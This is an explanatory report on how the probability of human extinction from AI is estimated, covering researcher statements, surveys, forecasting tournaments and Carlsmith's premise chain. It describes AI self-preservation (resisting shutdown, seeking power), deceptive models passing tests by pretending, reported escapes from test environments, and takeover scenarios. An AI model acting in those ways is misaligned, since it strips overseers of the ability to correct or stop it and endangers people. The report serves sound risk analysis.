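# Estimating the Risk of Human Extinction from AI and Acting on Low-Probability Catastrophes

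## What is being estimated

The risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI systems, or people who use them, cause the death of every human being. Nothing like it has happened before, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. Researchers, forecasters and company executives still publish estimates, which range from well under 1% to above 50%, partly because people are answering different questions.

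Specialists argued about this for years before the argument reached the general public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. He replied that Coxon was right and that he put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, added that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in the next few years. All three posts appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Marks was writing in a personal capacity, according to *Anthropic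 researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

The posts make three different claims. Coxon gave a deadline of about 2030 and no probability. Hubinger gave a probability, an outcome and a deadline of about 2036. Marks gave no number, and his outcome includes disasters short of human extinction.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Similar warnings had spread much less widely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to the public having meanwhile turned against data centres,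 and partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience has no bearing on whether Hubinger's 10% estimate is right.

Some critics suspected that the warnings were marketing, since both companies were preparing to sell shares. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left before any of his equity vested, which weakens the charge against him but does less to answer it for Hubinger, who stayed. Other sceptics looked at the incidents that had helped push Coxon to speak, in which AI models broke out of tests and into real companies' computers. Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that these had generally been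 security incidents, a kind of problem with known remedies. This is largely compatible with Hubinger's view, since he called the risk from existing models "low", according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). His 10% estimate is for later systems that improve themselves, and GDN Online pointed out that he did not explain how they would kill everyone.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe

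**Extinction** means the death of every human being. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains in *Extinction of the human species* that, to cause it, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce.

An **existential catastrophe** is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The usual definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If AI systems permanently took over all important decisions, that would count even if nobody died. Because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, a person's probability of existential catastrophe can never be lower than their probability of extinction. It may be much higher if they think AI systems in charge would probably leave people alive.

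A **global catastrophe** kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. The threshold is a matter of convention. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of damage) and another of 10% of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. This report uses the 10% threshold. A global catastrophe need not be existential, because humanity might recover. An AI takeover that killed no one would be existential but not a global catastrophe in this sense.

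Writers do not keep to these distinctions. ÓhÉigeartaigh uses "existential" and "extinction" interchangeably because the review covers only risks related to extinction. The best-known public statement on the subject, a 2023 open letter, called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It named extinction, the strictest outcome, but gave no probability.

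### What the quoted numbers refer to

AI researchers informally call such an estimate **p(doom)**, the probability of doom. "Doom" has no fixed meaning. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. As a result, the views Scribner collects differ widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI scientist, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

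Four more people come up constantly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* has figures for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has answered the question many times. His answers include one in a remote interview in July 2025, transcribed in dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), one in a broadcast interview quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, and one to the BBC in the week of Coxon's resignation, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Paul Christiano once led alignment at OpenAI and joined its foundation's board in September 2026. In November he gave a lecture series in Toronto, quoted at length in Wells's *Driverless* (2026),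 and was then interviewed in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Period and conditions | Where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | above 10% | all humans die | ten years | Axios |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no period | Axios |
| Musk | about 20% | "doom", without a definition | no period | Scribner |
| Hinton, July 2025 | 20% | all humans die | 20 years | dig.watch |
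| Hinton, broadcast interview | 10% to 20% | AI takes over | no period | Fortune |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | extinction | no period | Semafor |
| Christiano, November 2026 | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | three years, if development stays as fast as possible | Wells |
| Christiano, November 2026 | nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | one year | Patel |

Only Hubinger's figure and Hinton's from July 2025 come with both a clear statement that everyone dies and a date. Hinton's interviewer had to ask whether he meant a 20% chance of losing everybody or the certain loss of 20% of people, and Hinton confirmed the first.

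Hinton's other answers are harder to interpret. Fortune has also reported his 10% to 20% as the chance that AI wipes out humans *after* the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The same range has therefore been used for a takeover, for extinction, and for extinction if superintelligence arrives. These three probabilities are equal only if superintelligence is certain to arrive and a takeover always kills everyone. Hinton may believe something close to that, but more likely the figure is too rough to reflect these distinctions. His own description of such numbers as "all just gut feelings" suggests this.

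Christiano defined the outcome more carefully. He uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process. But he regards a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if nobody dies, so he is estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe. Comparing his estimate with Hubinger's requires a further probability, that a takeover kills everyone. If that were one in five (a figure chosen only for illustration), a 50% chance of takeover would mean a 10% chance of extinction.

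Public accounts left out some of this detail. Wells presented the lecture under the line "AI will probably kill most of us". Christiano had made the weaker claim that an AI accident was the *most likely reason* most of his audience would die. Heart disease is the most common cause of death in the world, but most people die of something else. Some headlines also paired the one-year figure with his seat on the OpenAI board, though he had stressed that he spoke as a private citizen, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

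### Credence, conditions and time

All of these numbers are **credences**, which are probabilities that express how strongly someone believes something, not measured frequencies such as the share of flights that crash. In betting terms, a person with a credence of 10% in an event should consider odds of nine to one against it fair. Two people can hold the same credence on very different grounds. One may base the 10% on a well-tested model, and the other on little more than a sense that the event is unlikely but not negligible. The second person should revise their credence much more when new evidence comes in.

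This helps explain the reaction in September. Axios observed that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. To outsiders, it sounded like an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster for the next generation of planes. They wrongly assumed that the number came from an engineering calculation, but their alarm was reasonable, because someone who sincerely holds a credence of 10% should act on it as they would on any other 10% probability.

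A **conditional probability** is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Write E for extinction by some date and S for the arrival of superintelligence by that date. Then

P(E) = P(S) × P(E given S) + P(not S) × P(E given not S).

If someone thinks superintelligence is 50% likely by the date in question, puts the chance of extinction at 15% if it arrives, and sees no danger from AI otherwise, their overall probability of extinction from AI is 7.5%. Quoting the 15% without its condition makes their estimate appear twice as high as it is.

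Figures from Christiano's interview allow the same calculation in reverse. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one third if the industry does not slow down, and said the risk of takeover in that year would be "significantly more than" 10% with developers moving at full speed. If a takeover so soon would require superintelligence, his figures imply a more than 30% chance that superintelligence built that quickly would take over.

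The condition in that case is about what people do, and such conditions matter most for policy. A probability that assumes no precautions measures how much is at stake in taking them. If the forecaster instead allows for everything people will probably do, the estimate is lower, and the more effort the forecaster expects, the lower it is. Two people can therefore agree about the technology and differ in their p(doom) because one has more faith in governments.

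The last thing to fix is the **time horizon**. If the risk is the same every year, and p is the probability over n years, the yearly risk r satisfies

1 − p = (1 − r)ⁿ.

If the risk is the same each year, a 10% chance of extinction over ten years is a yearly risk of about 1.05%, because the chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895. At that rate, the chance of surviving a century is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, which leaves a 65% chance of extinction. An estimate of 3% by 2100, spread over the 74 years from 2026, comes to about 0.04% a year. The yearly risk in the first estimate is therefore about twenty-five times that in the second, though 10% is only about three times 3%.

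Christiano's two figures are also consistent with each other. A 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year at a constant rate, which fits "significantly more than" 10% for the year ahead if nobody slows down.

Assuming a constant rate makes estimates easier to compare, but it poorly represents how people expect AI risk to change over time. Christiano said that much of the risk lay later in the three years, though he also saw meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months. A person could consistently estimate the risk at 10% for the coming decade and only 12% for the whole century if they believed that the danger peaks when the first superhuman systems appear and mostly passes if people survive that period. The 65% comes from assuming a constant rate, so it should not be attributed to Hubinger.

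### Misuse and loss of control

**Misuse** is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, with the system doing what its user wants. The usual examples are designing a biological weapon, mounting a very large cyberattack and crippling the infrastructure that cities depend on. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that progress in biology is already reducing the money, expertise and equipment needed to make a dangerous pathogen, and that AI could speed this up, which might eventually enable a small group to cause a global catastrophe. Few groups would want to, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to wipe out everyone except several thousand of its own members. It tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out attacks with nerve agent. States could also misuse AI, which could make their offensive weapons more powerful or help a military crisis to escalate.

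**Loss of control** is harm done by AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and that their developers cannot stop. Hinton explained how this could arise in the July 2025 interview. A system that acts on someone's behalf has to set itself intermediate goals, much as a traveller from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Some intermediate goals, such as gaining power and not being switched off, help with almost any task, so a system might resist its operators even if nobody built hostility into it. The scenarios that researchers fear most also involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors faster than people can follow. Such a system could then kill people deliberately, if it treats them as an obstacle, or as a side effect of pursuing another aim. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a system that alters the Earth's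 environment on a large scale for its own purposes and is indifferent to whether humans survive.

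## Asking researchers and forecasters

Journalists ask people like Hinton and Christiano to estimate the risk because they are prominent, so their answers are a poor guide to what most researchers believe. Surveys ask hundreds or thousands of AI researchers the same question. Forecasting tournaments ask people with a good record of prediction, give them months to argue with each other, and reward them for doing it well. The typical answers are lower than the famous ones, mostly between 0.4% and 10%. How much weight they deserve depends on who replied, how the organisers worded the question, and whether skill at predicting next year's events carries over to predicting human extinction.

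### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes what was then the largest survey of its kind, answered by 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Katja Grace runs the survey for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Her team wrote to everyone whose address they could find among people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, about 20,000 in all, and paid those who took part.

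The team randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. One group estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe ...". A second group estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third group answered the first group's question with a limit of 100 years. Everyone also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For that question, they had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

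| What respondents estimated | Number who answered | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control over AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Long-run outcome is extremely bad, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

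The medians don't show how widely the answers vary. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the broadest question, more than three times the median. The mean is so much higher because nobody can answer below zero, while some people answer far above 5%. If five researchers said 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%, and one person would contribute 13 of those 16.2 points. The median is the middle researcher's answer, while the mean is the probability you would hold if you thought every researcher equally likely to be right. The mean was 14.4% for the 100-year version, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and 9% for the question with five outcomes. A journalist could therefore accurately report the result of the same survey as 5%, 9%, 14% or 16%.

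Some of the answers are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, but its median was 10%, against 5% for the broader question. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, though random assignment should have given the groups similar views. Perhaps the narrower wording made a particular story easier to picture. The question with five outcomes assumes that machines overtake people, which ought to make disaster more likely, yet it produced the lowest mean.

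Wording had a much larger effect on dates. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, and the same chance for every *occupation* by 2116, though it is hard to see how machines could do all the tasks but not the jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites this 69-year gap as an example of how much framing can change experts' answers.

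An experiment on the general public produced the largest wording effect. The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked one group of college graduates for the risk of extinction as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. They showed another group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". That group's median answer was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

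If AI researchers are this suggestible, their answer of 5% could reflect almost any belief about the risk. Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a person whose real guess was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that if the effect were real and lasting, thinking more about the subject should have led researchers towards tiny numbers, but those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. Those are good reasons not to divide the researchers' answers by a million. The experiment still suggests that many people have no settled probability for something so unfamiliar, and come up with one that depends on how the question is asked.

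The survey's questions also combine extinction with severe, permanent disempowerment, so in this report's terms the answers are about existential catastrophe. They don't show how much of the 5% is extinction alone. AI Impacts counts this among the survey's main limitations. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and Grace suspects that literal extinction may be only a small part of what they had in mind.

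The median probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues report that concern still fell slightly between 2022 and 2023, with the mean dropping from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents giving at least 10% dropping from 48% to 38%. Concern fell even though ChatGPT came out in that year and researchers moved their forecasts for human-level AI 13 years closer. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025, and the 2023 answers are now three years old in a field that has changed enormously.

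### Who replies, and why they disagree

Only 15% of the people invited took the 2023 survey. If worried researchers are more willing to answer questions about the future of AI, the results will overstate how worried researchers are. AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that 95% of those who answered anything stayed to the end, so few can have left on reaching the questions about extinction. The best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Committed campaigners therefore cannot be producing that figure, though they could still be raising the mean, which depends heavily on the highest answers.

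Selection also happens earlier, when people choose a career. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Someone who expected AI to end in catastrophe would have a reason not to build it. This bias would make the estimates too low, and inviting researchers more carefully would not remove it.

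People who already care about the subject give far higher numbers in surveys. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a questionnaire before a summit on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Nobody answered below 5%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war that caused either outcome would count too, and one respondent who saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment put extinction itself below 10%. The respondents know the arguments about AI risk better than almost anyone, but the organisers had invited people who work on existential risk, and people seldom take up that work unless they already find the arguments convincing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a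 still higher mean among the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event started, their mean answer was 50.5% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts one.

Researchers have also put the AI Impacts question to AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives the results for 241 models from 33 developers. Because the models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about AI risk, their answer reflects the existing debate more than it adds a new opinion.

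A person can also give a substantial probability of extinction without treating it as their main concern. When another large survey asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. This is compatible with the median of 5%, because someone who puts extinction at one in twenty, with no date specified, may well worry more about something they expect to happen soon. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

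In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 replies, two-thirds of them from academics. Their opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The other group saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

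People in the first cluster also knew less about AI safety research. Of all the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any purpose, which Hinton illustrated with the trip to the airport. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

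Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. It may also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. When Field gave respondents one of four short texts to read, three of them warnings about advanced technology, their views hardly changed. The survey does show that a typical respondent asked about extinction may never have heard the main argument for expecting it.

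Researchers' views also seem to vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than those at frontier labs that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. This may be because lab staff know something outsiders do not, or because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to join labs, and the interviews cannot separate these explanations.

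### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people months to consider the extinction question, on which a survey respondent might spend a few seconds. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, joined teams, wrote out their reasons, argued, and revised their forecasts. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions.

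It is hard to reward accurate forecasts of human extinction, because no one would survive to be paid. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes how the tournament's organisers dealt with this. They rewarded participants for arguments that persuaded others and for correct forecasts of smaller events that might precede a disaster, such as a limited nuclear exchange. They also rewarded participants for correctly guessing what others would answer, a method known as reciprocal scoring. People who are good at this also tend to be good at short-range forecasting, though nobody knows whether they are better at forecasting the year 2100. Superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%.

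The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among all superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among nuclear and biological experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. "Extinction" here meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, a slightly looser definition than the death of everyone. Grace and colleagues quote these medians with 95% confidence intervals, which run from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. These intervals show how much the median might have changed with a different sample of participants from the same pool, not where the true risk probably lies.

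The organisers had hoped that the two sides would learn from each other and converge, but they ended roughly as far apart as they began. Astral Codex Ten notes that they did agree where there was a clear record to go on, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They split over things that have never happened. They also split more widely the worse the outcome. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director, gives the figures for all causes together. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 at 20%, about twice the superforecasters' 9%. For extinction they said 6%, six times the superforecasters' 1%. (At one point Karger quotes the 6% and 1% as the figures for AI, which is a slip.)

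There are reasons to doubt both groups. Of the experts, 42% had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background reading on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, and the experts may have hesitated to stray far from these. As for the superforecasters, some participants complained afterwards about the quality of the discussion. One remembered a teammate who thought humanity could not die out unless God decided it, and another had seen people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, wrote in an account quoted at length by Astral Codex Ten that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also thought 59 questions were too many to debate in depth, and found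 that many of his colleagues took recent progress in AI for another round of hype.

McCluskey's last point suggests that the superforecasters were calm because they did not expect advanced AI to arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, would exist by 2070. In this later survey, their median for extinction by 2100 was 1% with the assumption and about 0.225% without it, so the assumption more than quadrupled their estimate. The 1% is usually compared with the tournament's 0.38%, which makes the increase look smaller.

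This allows a rough check on what they believed about AGI. The overall probability of extinction must be at least the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by the chance of extinction if it arrives by then. For a person who held both of the later figures, the chance of AGI by 2070 could therefore be no higher than 0.225 ÷ 1, or 22.5%. Medians for a group need not obey this rule, but the result gives an idea of how unlikely AGI by 2070 must have seemed to many of them. Doubts about AGI arriving do not explain the whole gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts, though. Even assuming AGI, the superforecasters' figure was a third of what the AI experts gave without that assumption, so the two groups also disagreed about what AGI would do.

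The institute then ran a smaller study to find out whether the discussion had been too shallow. It brought together 22 people from the extremes: sceptics, whose median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.1%, and a concerned group, whose median was 25%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments by the end, but the two groups still converged very little.

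Despite their different headline numbers, the two groups made similar forecasts on some questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance that AI causes extinction or some other very severe decline in human population or wellbeing at 30%, not far from the concerned group's 40%. Most of these sceptics therefore saw a danger from AI but thought it lay further off, which may mean more time to deal with it.

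### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament took place before ChatGPT was released. To track current views, the institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public since mid-2025. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry staff, some from leading AI companies.

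Its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major harms, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050 was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. They thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The superforecasters' answer helps in interpreting the 2022 results because it shows that they don't dismiss the risks of AI in general. Many of them doubt that a serious accident would escalate to the death of everyone.

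Another question was about global catastrophe, meaning here that over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The panel gave separate forecasts for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, and one in which it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the expert medians for a catastrophe caused by AI:

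| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase in risk, which fits the two later dates, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The table does not quite measure how much risk a developer would add by speeding up, because a world where AI has advanced rapidly by 2030 may differ from the slow one in other ways too, such as weaker regulation.

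With rapid AI progress, the LEAP experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, which implies a chance of about 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. With slow progress, the share attributed to AI was about 30%. None of these figures is a probability of extinction. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 2.13%, between five and six times their figure for extinction. If the same ratio held for the LEAP experts, their 10% would correspond to an extinction risk of a little under 2%, but the survey provides no evidence that it does.

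Combining the two rows of the table into a single estimate would require the probability of each scenario, which the panel did not give. The experts were asked what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. In its first report, in 2025, the institute described the average answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, and readers pointed out the mistake.

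A forecast of how people will vote is different from a probability. Someone might predict that a candidate will get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of colleagues to see it as rapid, would have answered 25% for a scenario they gave no chance at all. A smaller problem was that even the scenario that matches reality best may match it badly. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The mistake affected only the description of the results. But because the percentages are predicted vote shares, they cannot serve as the missing weights.

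### Can a track record settle it?

If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to score the forecasts, and if it survives, we learn little about which forecast was right. Suppose someone thinks that the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are equally likely to be right. Both groups expect humanity to survive to 2100, the superforecasters with 99.62% confidence and the experts with 97%. If it does, then by Bayes' rule, nearly eighty years of survival will have lowered the probability that the experts were right only from 50% to 0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.9962), which is 49.3%.

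*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both did much better than educated members of the public. These results, which also cover subjects such as climate technology, don't support the simplest reason for siding with the superforecasters, that they are better at forecasting. They give no reason to prefer the experts either. The two groups were about equally accurate three years ahead and still disagreed eightfold about extinction, so we can't decide whose extinction estimate to believe from short-range accuracy alone.

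Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and forecasters have repeatedly made the same mistake. In 2022 the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million. According to a leak cited by Astral Codex Ten, training GPT-4 had already cost $63 million by 2023. In spring 2026 the LEAP experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

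The superforecasters' own figures support only a limited upward correction to their extinction estimates. If their only mistake in 2022 was to doubt that AGI would come, then someone now certain of AGI by 2070 should replace their estimate with the 1% they gave on that assumption. Faster progress might also make AGI more dangerous, as the LEAP panellists argued. In that case 1% would be too low, but we can't work out by how much from benchmark scores. When the institute went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most did not want to change their answers. Superforecasters have since revised their views about AI's importance. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, those on the panel raised their estimates of its impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Their median date for AGI, if it comes this century, is now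 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. They also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts do.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a more worried group, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. Their median forecasts for that year's tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate, so this group's concern didn't come from overestimating how fast AI was improving. Neither their accuracy about the speed of progress nor the superforecasters' errors about it show which group is right about the danger.

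In its study of 22 sceptics and concerned people, the institute looked for an event by 2030 that both sides agreed would show who was right. It asked them how they would revise their estimates after various developments. The best question it found would be expected to narrow the gap of 20 to 25 percentage points between the groups by only about one point. For the concerned group, the most informative question was whether independent evaluators would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance. If it happened, Karger says, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, which would still be 25 times lower than the concerned group's starting estimate.

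## Breaking the catastrophe into steps

Someone who puts the risk at 3% has folded many separate judgements into one number, and a person who disagrees cannot tell which of them to dispute. Step-by-step estimates bring those judgements into the open. The estimator writes the catastrophe as a chain of events, gives each event a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies. For three events the rule is

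P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This is exact no matter how closely the events are related. But the inputs are credences, so their product cannot be better supported than they are.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith built the best-known chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Advanced systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. Planning systems make plans and carry them out. Strategically aware systems understand, with reasonable accuracy, how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

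| Premise (all by 2070) | Credence, given the premises above it | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
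| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, informed by research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. He gives the second premise 80% because planning and an understanding of the wider world seem useful for much of the work people want from AI. He leaves the other 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised systems do that work instead.

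Premise 3 compares the difficulty of building an AI system with the right aims to that of building one with the wrong aims that a company would still want to release. Developers train an AI system by selecting for behaviour that scores well, without directly choosing or understanding the aims it ends up with. A system with the wrong aims might pass its tests, perhaps by pretending, and a company might release it because it is profitable or because a rival is about to release a similar one. But training against visible power-seeking may work well, tests should expose many problems, and companies have strong reasons not to release a product that could turn on them. Carlsmith found the comparison hard to judge and settled on a probability of 40%.

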